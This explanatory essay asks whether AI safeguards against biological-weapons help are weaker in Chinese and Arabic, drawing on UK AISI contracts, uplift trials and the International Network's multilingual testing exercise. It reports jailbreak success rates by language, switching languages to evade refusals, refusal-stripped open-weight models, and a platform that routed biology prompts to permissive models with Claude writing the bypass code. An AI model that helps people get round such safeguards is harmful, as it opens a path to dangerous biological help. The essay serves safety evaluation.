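# Are AI safeguards against biological-weapons help weaker in Chinese and Arabic than in English?

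## What is being compared, and where did the question come from?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily answer questions about biology and chemistry. Nearly everyone who asks has an innocent reason, but a few people might want help with a pathogen or a nerve agent. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers and governments have tested those safeguards mostly in English. One question is whether they work as well when the user writes in Chinese or Arabic. Another is whether models from Chinese or Arab developers have safeguards as good as those on American models. People tend to treat these as one question, and the confusion dates back to at least February 2024, when a small British government contract drew press attention.

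### Two translation contracts

The buyer was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the British government launched in November 2023 to test advanced AI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In early 2024 it was still small, with two dozen researchers according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published on 9 February 2024.

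On 15 February DSIT (2024) published notice of a £47,848.94 contract with Link Up Mitaka, a Leeds company, for work between 5 February and 31 March. The institute wanted several sets of biology and chemistry questions and answers translated from English into at least Mandarin, Arabic, Korean and French. DSIT said the institute would use them in automated benchmarks to evaluate how much language models "may lower the barrier to bioterrorism or other malicious activity". In such a benchmark, a program puts a fixed set of questions to a model and marks its answers.

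Six months later, on 14 August, DSIT (2024) announced a second contract with the same company, worth £37,879.50 and running until February 2025. It covered at least Mandarin, Arabic and French. It no longer included Korean, and DSIT gave no reason. DSIT also no longer mentioned bioterrorism, writing only that the translations would help the institute to "better assess the capabilities of AI models". The translation work was evidently part of a wider effort, since DSIT had published *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), a tender for work on the tests themselves, the day before.

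In total, the work comes to about £86,000 of translation. Press accounts in February 2024 instead described a British test of chatbots "developed in" Chinese and Arabic, which suggests products from places like China or Saudi Arabia. Neither notice names a model, a developer or a country of origin, so the institute may have put the translated questions to Chinese-built models. But the companies it has named as testing partners, in AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it more likely planned to ask Western models the same questions in more languages. "Developed in Arabic" is also an odd description of a leading chatbot, since one chatbot can work in many languages. As a 2024 essay in TIME pointed out, ChatGPT turned out on release to handle at least 80, which surprised AI developers.

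Sets of questions and answers measure capability, meaning what a model knows or can do when it does answer. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. These sets don't test whether a chatbot would hand over something dangerous, although the press phrase also suggests that they do. To measure refusal, a tester gives the model requests it ought to decline and counts how many it declines.

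AISI itself tested models' knowledge of chemistry and biology separately from their safeguards. In April 2024, just after the first translation contract ended, it tested five publicly available large language models under four headings, listed in its *Fourth progress report* as cyber, "Chem-Bio", safeguards and autonomous systems. On the chemistry and biology questions, which measured knowledge, AISI found that several models gave answers on a par with those of PhD-level experts. Translated question sets would presumably come under the same heading and show whether a model that answers virology questions well in English also does so in Arabic.

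The two measurements can affect each other, though. If a model refuses a benchmark question, the marking program may record a wrong answer, making a model with strong safeguards appear to know less than it does. A low score in Mandarin could therefore mean that the model knows less in Mandarin or that it refuses more often in Mandarin, which have opposite implications for safety. Testers can get some information about safeguards from a question set if they record refusals separately. It is unclear from the notices whether the institute planned to do this.

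Marking the replies is also difficult, and it adds to the cost of a multilingual benchmark beyond translation. In the April exercise, AISI used a model as the marker and tuned it to agree with human experts. On a held-out set, it marked as correct less than 1% of the replies that the humans had marked incorrect. It did worse on partly correct replies. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.52 between the automated marker and the humans, against 0.8 among the humans themselves. A marker that agrees well with humans in English may not do so in Arabic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends checking such model judges separately in every language. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological,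 radiological and nuclear.)

The institute does not appear to have published any biology results by language, so we don't know what the translated questions showed. It has worked across languages on other subjects. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages of whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks. Britain also helped lead a joint government exercise on whether models that seem safe in English are safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*. The lack of published biology results doesn't show whether the institute found anything alarming. Test items in this field can themselves contain sensitive detail, and the Frontier Model Forum describes keeping such evaluations private as increasingly standard. The institute could still publish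 summary scores by language while keeping the test items private, and those scores would be useful.

### Whose chatbot, and in which language?

"Chinese- and Arabic-language chatbots" can mean chatbots that users write to in Chinese or Arabic, or chatbots whose developers are in China or the Arab world. The first sense concerns prompt language and the second concerns model origin. Any prompt language can go with any model origin, which gives four combinations.

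| | The user writes in English | The user writes in Chinese or Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| **Western developer** | ChatGPT, in English | ChatGPT, in Mandarin or Arabic |
| **Chinese or Arab developer** | DeepSeek, in English | DeepSeek, in Mandarin; Falcon, in Arabic |

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that gives its models the same name, and Falcon is a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The bottom left-hand cell is the easiest to forget. English speakers can use Chinese models, and people who mean harm do not limit themselves to one country's products. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, had used four American products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) as well as the Chinese DeepSeek.

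The most natural comparison, ChatGPT in English against DeepSeek in Mandarin, changes both the model and the language, so it can't isolate the effect of language. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Western model refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests in English and 90% of the same requests in Mandarin, while a Chinese model refuses 80% in English and 85% in Mandarin. The language gap is a model's refusal rate in English minus its refusal rate in the other language for the same requests. It is 5 points for the Western model and minus 5 for the Chinese model, which refuses more often in Mandarin.

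The Western model in English and the Chinese model in Mandarin differ by 10 points, but the share due to language depends on the order of comparison. If we change the language first and then the model, language accounts for 5 points and the model's origin for 5. If we change the model first, origin accounts for 15 points, and the switch to Mandarin then reduces the difference by 5. Both calculations are correct. Because the effect of language depends on the model, no single figure describes how writing in Mandarin affects a safeguard, and a tester who fills only two diagonally opposite cells of the table cannot discover this.

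The remedies also differ. If ChatGPT refuses less often in Arabic, OpenAI can work on its Arabic safeguards. If DeepSeek refuses less often in every language, more Arabic or Mandarin safety work by companies in San Francisco won't help, and the people to persuade are in China. A government that had read only the headline "Chinese chatbots less safe" would not know which developers to contact.

Results for Arabic and Chinese should be considered separately. Chinese developers have strong reasons to make their models work well in Mandarin, and Chinese users can choose among many domestic products. An Arabic speaker may well be using an American or Chinese model, built mostly by people who do not speak Arabic.

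### Knowing, refusing and helping

Even within a single cell of the table, "safe" could mean several things. A model with strong safeguards and high capability might know a great deal and refuse to share it. Another, with weak safeguards and low capability, might answer everything and get most of it wrong. Anyone who tested only one of these properties would badly misjudge one of the models.

A model can refuse dangerous requests less often in Arabic than in English and still give out the same amount of accurate harmful information, as another example with invented numbers shows. In English, the model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests and answers ten. 80% of those answers are correct, so the user gets eight correct answers. In Arabic, the model refuses only 80 of the same requests, a gap of 10 percentage points. But its Arabic is poor and only 40% of its twenty answers are correct, so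 the user again gets eight correct answers.

It would be a mistake to relax at this. Suppose the developer improves the model's Arabic until it matches the English, and leaves the safeguards alone. The refusal rates stay where they were, and the user who writes in Arabic now gets sixteen correct answers. A language gap that did no harm in a weak model can start to matter as the model gets better, without anybody having loosened anything. (The sum is rough. Real users rephrase and try again, and the requests that slip through may be the easy ones.)

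The essay in TIME kept these matters apart more carefully than most of the discussion in 2024. It criticised studies of AI and biological weapons for doing almost no testing outside English. Its argument was about capability, namely that a person who reads little English gains from being able to ask questions and get good answers in another language. That could be true even if every safeguard worked equally well in every language, and the essay expressly did not claim that models give more dangerous answers in Pashto, Arabic or Russian than in English.

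A higher refusal rate is not always better, because a model may also decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. This is a particular risk in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times that the information for making a bioweapon is also the information for making an antidote or a vaccine. A model that refused every question containing the word "virus" would score 100% on a set of dangerous requests but be useless to a doctor. If a model refuses more often in Arabic than in English, it may recognise danger better in Arabic, or it may understand Arabic badly and refuse harmless questions about vaccines too. Interpreting a refusal rate for dangerous requests therefore requires the rate for harmless requests on similar subjects in the same language.

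Uplift, the measure people ultimately care about, is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other resources available to them, such as web search. A model can answer a dangerous question correctly and still provide no uplift, because the user could have found the answer in a library or because the hard part is the laboratory work. A high test score therefore doesn't guarantee uplift. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models scored 55% to 61% on a virology test on which leading experts averaged 22%, but that a laboratory trial published in February 2026 found no significant uplift for novices.

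The Frontier Model Forum holds that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the goal is to measure uplift rather than whether a model complies with its developer's policy, and that static questions and answers are a poor substitute for studies with people. By that standard, the first British notice was too ambitious. Its phrase "lower the barrier to bioterrorism" refers to uplift, but a translated question set can show only that a model has some of the knowledge that uplift would require. The August 2024 wording, about assessing capabilities, more accurately described what the funded work could do.

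Refusal is still worth studying. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and nobody is going to run one for each model in each language. Refusal rates are cheap to measure, and a large gap between languages is a sign that a safeguard is not working as its developer intended. However, they cannot show that a model has made an attack more likely.

### The layers of a safeguard

Several mechanisms could produce what a user sees as a single refusal from a chatbot, and they may not all work equally well in Arabic.

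The outermost layer of safeguards is the AI developer's usage policy. These policies forbid terrorism, as The Irish Times notes. A policy can't stop anyone by itself, but it gives the company grounds to close an account. The next layer is access control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted-access programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. Once a user has access, software can inspect each request and block suspicious ones. Requests that pass go to the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. A further filter may check the answer and replace it with a prepared safe response. Finally, the company monitors accounts over time, which can expose a user whose requests look innocent individually.

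The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model or a filter around it declines to answer in substance, combines the effects of several of these safeguards. That is fine for describing what an ordinary user faces, but anyone who wants to repair a weakness needs to know which layer failed. A developer might have trained its model thoroughly in Mandarin but added a filter that works well in English and badly in Mandarin. Or an excellent filter might hide the weakness of a model that would answer almost anything. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the underlying model, the filters or both, and it wants testers to examine the model and the deployed product separately. Most tests miss account monitoring altogether, because a researcher who sends 500 requests and counts the refusals doesn't learn whether a real user would have lost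 their account after the tenth.

All this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces) and run it on their own computers. The developer's account monitoring and its filters on requests and answers then no longer apply, because they run on the developer's servers. Vetting users no longer controls who has access. The usage policy may remain as a licence, but nobody is in a position to enforce it. Only trained refusal remains, because it is part of the parameters, and people with modest skill can remove it by training the model further.

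"Uncensored" versions of this kind circulate openly. The British institute has tested 14 models on fraud and cybercrime in about 20,000 evaluations. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that uncensored open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails, although the text-based models offered little practical help with fraud overall. A result about fraud is at most suggestive about virology. Developers also cannot recall a model's parameters once people have copied them, so the decision to publish is the last firm point of control. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes tying that decision to demonstrated safety, and withholding or restricting a model when the threat of misuse is credible.

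Comparisons between Chinese and Western models can also confuse origin with openness. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If a tester downloads DeepSeek, runs it without filters and compares it with ChatGPT as OpenAI serves it, the Chinese model will probably look worse, and part of the difference will be due to the missing filters. A fair test would compare DeepSeek's own app with ChatGPT, with all layers of safeguards in place, or DeepSeek's parameters with those of a Western open-weight model such as Google's Gemma, with the outer layers removed from both.

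## Why would a weaker safeguard in one language matter?

Suppose a chatbot refuses dangerous biology questions less often in Arabic than in English. People who worry about this usually have something like the following argument in mind:

1. Language models can give a person real help towards a biological weapon.
2. Safeguards are what keeps that help from people who ask for it.
3. Someone who wants the help can choose which language to ask in.
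4. So a model's protection is only as good as it is in the worst-protected language.

If this is right, an average refusal rate across ten languages is of little use to a developer, because a malicious user won't spread requests evenly across them. I think the argument mostly works, though each premise needs qualifying.

### How much help do models give?

The strictest test so far is the laboratory trial of February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the web. The five tasks together imitated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus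 standing in for a dangerous one. The researchers did not give participants protocols or tell them which materials to use.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

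The group with access to language models did better on four of the five tasks, most visibly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the language models may have had no effect, but a tenfold boost is very unlikely.

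This was in effect an English-language trial, because Hong and colleagues admitted only people with enough English to follow written technical and safety protocols. The models ran without the filters that developers call safety classifiers, so the trial measured what models can do for a novice and did not test the filters in any language.

Models help much more with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems ranging from multiple-choice virology to programming simulated laboratory equipment, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked under only one condition. Models raised accuracy a little over threefold, from about 5% to over 17%. The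 paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of accuracies. On the virology test where experts averaged 22%, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without.

Models made no clear difference on a long virology exercise, where people scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, models help partly by finding the right literature, which could be worth even more to someone who reads little English. The researchers do not state the language of the study, but the instructions they print are in English.

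The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains a similar result. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the group using models did, less than three times as many. The institute's description of the result doesn't give the success rates or the language people worked in.

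Transformer also quotes the institute as finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Hong and colleagues found, because novices "can succeed" even if their success rate is low and the model gives them only a small advantage over the web.

So models clearly help novices to answer questions and write plans, but in mid-2025 their help with laboratory work was modest at best. The laboratory finding may already be out of date. According to the Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months it took to publish the trial. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance for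 its current models.

None of these studies gives a figure for Chinese or Arabic, so anyone who says models provide uplift in those languages is extrapolating from work that was done, or probably done, in English.

### Do safeguards withhold the help?

A weaker safeguard in Chinese or Arabic matters only if the safeguard works in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it does, because 89.6% of their participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from automated analysis of what people wrote about their work, so anyone who didn't mention a refusal was counted as having had no trouble. Developers may also have been willing to let their models answer many of the questions. When the researchers gave the long virology exercise directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts.

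The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A safeguard that takes an expert many hours to defeat will stop most people, as long as it is equally strong in the language they use.

The best evidence that safeguards withhold help in practice comes from Anthropic, which described five cases in which working scientists used its models for biological research that it considered potentially dangerous. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved, so outsiders can't check its account.

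One of these scientists spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning research on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the scientist used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest class of models. The company judged that they provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. If the classifiers had been weaker in another language, the scientist might have done the same work with a much better model by writing in that language.

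In the other cases, a language gap would make no difference because the model already helps in English. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the work focused on weakening a virus. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, since it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to stop all research that someone could misuse. The language gap therefore matters only for requests that a developer refuses in English, which are a fraction of those that might worry a biosecurity expert.

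### Would anyone switch languages?

Switching languages is easy because translation software is free and chatbots themselves translate well between major languages. That does not show that people who want dangerous help actually switch.

People do switch models when one refuses their requests. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its products. The platform's developer knew that refusals annoyed these customers, and had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology prompts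 to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if Claude received a prompt of the kind it normally rejects. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described to it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

So at least one supplier responded to refusals by automatically looking for a more permissive route for its customers. The scientists did not have to do anything, and may not have known which model was answering them.

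Anthropic does not mention the language of the prompts in any of its five biological cases. This is only weak evidence that language played no part, because Anthropic was hiding which countries were involved, and naming a language could have revealed them. There is little other evidence, and the company says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

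The same report does show that people with weapons projects use Claude in their own languages. In its conventional-weapons cases, users had Claude write a Chinese specification for an anti-torpedo system and Russian briefings on evading trade controls. Anthropic does not say that using Chinese or Russian made Claude more compliant. The report also describes people using translation in an attempt to copy Claude's reasoning, but that attempt had nothing to do with biology.

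These users reveal a problem with the third premise, which assumes that a cunning person will look for the language with the weakest safeguard. Many people would just write in the language they work in. If a microbiologist who normally works in Arabic asks a dangerous question in Arabic, the Arabic safeguard is the one that matters, even if the Mandarin one is weaker. A gap can therefore do harm even if no English speaker thinks of exploiting it.

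### Is protection only as good as in the worst language?

Even if we grant all the premises, the conclusion is slightly off.

Someone can make the same request in several languages, so the lowest refusal rate among them is the most protection that refusals can offer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English, 90% in Mandarin and 80% in Arabic. If every request that gets through in English or Mandarin also gets through in Arabic, the model refuses 80% of requests in all three languages. If the failures were unrelated, it would refuse only 68% in all three (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). A real model would presumably fall somewhere between these cases, since some requests are more blatant than others in any language. Rewording a request in English has a similar effect.

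In another respect the conclusion is too pessimistic, because refusals are only part of the protection. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier seems to have blocked every exchange about the grant application, and the company investigated anyway. Someone who tries one language after another to find the weak one will be refused along the way, and each refusal gives the developer a chance to notice. These refusals only help if the developer keeps the records and its monitoring works in those languages too.

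### Are the answers any good in the other language?

One objection is that a model may also know less, or answer less accurately, in the language where it refuses less. The previous section showed how fewer refusals and worse answers can cancel out. How easily they do depends on how strong the safeguard is in English.

Less accurate answers in Arabic can offset a weaker safeguard, but they are least reassuring for the models with the strongest English safeguards. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 90% in Arabic answers ten times as many in Arabic, so its Arabic answers would have to be a tenth as accurate to cancel the gap. If a model refuses 50% in English and 41% in Arabic, the gap is also nine points, but a fall in accuracy from 80% in English to 68% in Arabic is enough to cancel it.

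The objection has more force for novices than this sum suggests, because wrong answers can set them back. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the paper on the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times that models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers, which doomed people's efforts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of bioweapons programmes, said in the same article that a person who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Reading the advice through translation software can only make its errors harder to spot.

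A trained biologist is better able to catch the mistakes but can still miss some. When Anthropic tested PhD-level experts on complex virology, those with its models worked faster and wrote better protocols than those with only the internet, but every protocol contained critical errors.

### Why not just use a permissive model in English?

A harder objection to answer is that a gap in ChatGPT's Arabic hardly matters if someone can get what they want in English from a model with weak safeguards, as the chikungunya platform did. If protection is only as good as it is in the worst language, it is also only as good as it is in the worst model, which may well be an open-weight one with its refusals trained away.

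The usual reply is that permissive models are less capable, and the bird flu case supports this for one company's products. The UK AI Security Institute, using outside data, estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. A language gap in a leading closed model would then give a malicious user access to its capabilities some months before an open model matched them. That could still be serious if a new model brought a sudden jump in dangerous capability, but it is less worrying than permanent access to help that is unavailable elsewhere. The estimate dates from late 2025 and covers models in general, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

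People also don't reliably choose the easiest option. The bird flu researcher kept using Claude's weakest models for weeks. Habit, cost and ignorance of the alternatives keep people from switching. A developer can also fix its own Arabic safeguards whatever its competitors do.

### Does laboratory skill remain the real barrier?

Some experts think information was never the main obstacle. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Much of the skill is in working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Biologists often call this tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down.

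Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American think-tank RAND, dispute that it protects us. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that language models can describe the elements of such a success in words. They also asked three models from 2024 how to recover live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the instructions accurate.

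However, having accurate instructions is different from producing a virus, and evidence about making explosives may not apply to virology. The laboratory trial is better evidence because people had to do the work, and only nine of 153 completed the core tasks even with the equipment and materials provided. But the trial only partly supports the sceptics. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people with only the web managed it. People had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models frequently supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Better models could remove such failures of knowledge, and Torres thinks that newer ones already make fewer of these errors.

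A lack of practical skill also limits novices equally in every language. If it stops them, safeguards matter less in English as well as in Arabic and Chinese, which gives no reason to accept a gap between them. It is also little comfort when the user is already a scientist with a laboratory, as in Anthropic's bird flu case, where the research group probably had samples of the virus available.

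## How have governments tested models across languages, and what did they find?

The fullest government work on this question comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies like the British institute. It launched in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Korea AISI, the South Korean member, lists the other nine as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. Neither China nor any Arabic-speaking country is a member. In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports finding no later one.

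The first test was a pilot in October and November 2024, which measured capability, not safeguards. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks: school mathematics, reading comprehension, and a set of questions in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gave no figures for Chinese or Arabic in its account of the pilot.

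The pilot was more useful for showing that testers can produce a difference of five to ten points without changing the model or the language. On the same mathematics questions, Singapore's team first got a score of 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. The teams' software read the model's answers differently and cut them off at different lengths. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, where the teams instructed the model differently, scores ran from 73.3 to 82.7. The language gaps that the network later reported are often about five to ten points too.

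### How the multilingual exercise worked

The second exercise, which Singapore and Japan led and the network presented in Paris in February 2025, is the one that tested safeguards. It covered ten languages: English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, French, Farsi, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 (27B) from Google.

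The testers took 699 prompts from three public datasets. Of these, 100 each were about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and 148 were about privacy. The other 251 were adversarial prompts, written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The datasets also included some innocent prompts.

The institutes then produced over 6,000 translated prompts, using both human and machine translation. Native speakers checked them, but some problems remained. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Some languages were also tested with only part of the set. Canada translated 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, but neither group included adversarial prompts, the hardest part of the test.

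Singapore ran the prompts on both models. A third model, the model judge, labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and as a refusal or not. Annotators from the participating institutes then labelled the answers in the languages they knew, and where their labels differed from the judge's, the human label was used.

An answer counts as acceptable if it is safe and relevant, even if it is not a refusal. If someone asks how to download pirated software without getting caught, for example, a model can suggest free software instead. On the 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property from the largest of the datasets, the two models refused only 44% and 23% in Mandarin, yet annotators found most of their Mandarin answers acceptable overall. The headline figures are acceptability rates, so a gap between languages in these figures is not the same as a gap in refusals. Both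 models have open weights, so the results are weak evidence about the filters around a commercial product such as ChatGPT.

### Small gaps on average, larger ones underneath

Annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. The better model stayed above 80% in every language and the other above 60%. Scores in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. This held for Mandarin and Japanese as well as for languages with far less training data, such as Kiswahili.

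Both models did worst on the adversarial prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's chapter shows that switching from English to Japanese affected one model much more than the other. Attacks on the first succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese, while attacks on the second succeeded 23% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese.

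This is limited evidence about safeguards in biology. In the examples that Vij and colleagues print, the adversarial prompts mostly try to make a model break a rule contained in the prompt itself, for instance by revealing a made-up password. A model that breaks the rule is bad at working out which instructions to follow, but it may still refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen.

English did worse than the other languages on privacy. Its acceptability rate was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other, though comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference. Some of the supporting evidence also comes from small prompt sets. France found both models 6 to 8 points better in French on a set of 36 privacy prompts, a difference of two or three answers per model. Japan reported 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English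 on a set of 48, a difference of one answer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that English is always the safest language.

In Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. Some Malay answers opened with a refusal and then immediately provided help. English answers about privacy followed a similar pattern. Such answers would be a serious failure in biology, because a malicious user can ignore the warning and use the instructions.

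The scoring guidelines accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and added a warning. Canada's Cantonese annotator thought this was questionable. Irrelevant answers also raised the scores. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt.

### Mandarin, Korean and French

Australia analysed the Mandarin answers with help from Data61, part of its national science agency. Both models gave acceptable answers more often in English than in Mandarin, and refused more often in English. On the adversarial prompts, 65% and 67% of their Mandarin answers were acceptable. Japan's figures imply about 74% and 77% for English, so the Mandarin gap on these prompts was probably about ten points, far smaller than the worst gap in Japanese.

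The annotators found many cases in which a model answered a risky question in one language and refused it in the other. They also found odd lapses of judgement, such as when both models objected to taking revenge on drug buyers who had not paid but did not mention that selling the drugs was also illegal. Some harmful answers in Mandarin were presented as academic, which is worrying for biology because a malicious user can easily claim to be doing research.

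The Korean annotators compared the answers to each adversarial prompt and found 127 cases in which the model answered substantially differently in Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29. If all 251 prompts went to both models, the net difference of 69 is roughly 14 percentage points. The models wrote fluent Korean, but in specialised fields such as healthcare they used terms inconsistently and sometimes made things up. This is the exercise's closest evidence on how well the models would handle biology in another language.

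Acceptability in French and English differed by only about 1% across all the prompts, but a developer who looked only at this average would have missed weaknesses in its French safeguards. Both models did 8 to 10 points better in English on the adversarial prompts and 6 to 8 points better in French on the small privacy set. Both scored above 90% in French on the ordinary prompts, but their scores on the adversarial prompts ranged from 20% to over 90%, depending on the type of attack.

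Canada's annotator found 21 cases in which the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, and only six in which both were equally unacceptable. Together with the Korean counts, this suggests that the safeguards often fail on different requests in different languages, so a person who asked in two languages would get more harmful answers than one who asked in only one. Some of this may be chance, because models can answer the same prompt differently when asked again, and a person who asked twice in English might also have got more harmful answers.

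### Could a model judge replace the annotators?

Human annotation is slow, so the institutes wanted to know how much they could rely on the judge. Its assessments differed from those of humans on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages, including English.

These rates are hard to interpret because the judge assessed both whether responses were acceptable and whether they were refusals. French has a rate of 8.3%, but according to the French chapter, the judge's acceptability ratings matched human ratings on 97% of tasks. It did worse at recognising refusals, where its ratings differed from human ratings on 8% of the ordinary prompts.

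Japan published the underlying counts for 400 ordinary prompts, and they make the judge look much worse than a disagreement rate of 18.9% suggests.

| Japanese answers to 400 prompts | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

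The judge missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the other's, but it never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. On refusals, a tester who used only the judge would have reported a rate of 17% for the first model, where humans found 38%.

The judge misses refusals partly because models writing in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tend to avoid a blunt "no", which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness in those cultures. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. In Kiswahili, it counted more refusals than the humans did, so testers cannot apply one correction to every language. Testers who trusted this judge could easily report a large gap between English and Japanese that did not exist.

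The judge could also be biased about content. It accepted an English story about a man with a Western name who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which the man had an Afghan name. The published rates may also understate how often the judge disagreed with humans. Japan's team noted that the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

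### No Arabic, and no biological weapons

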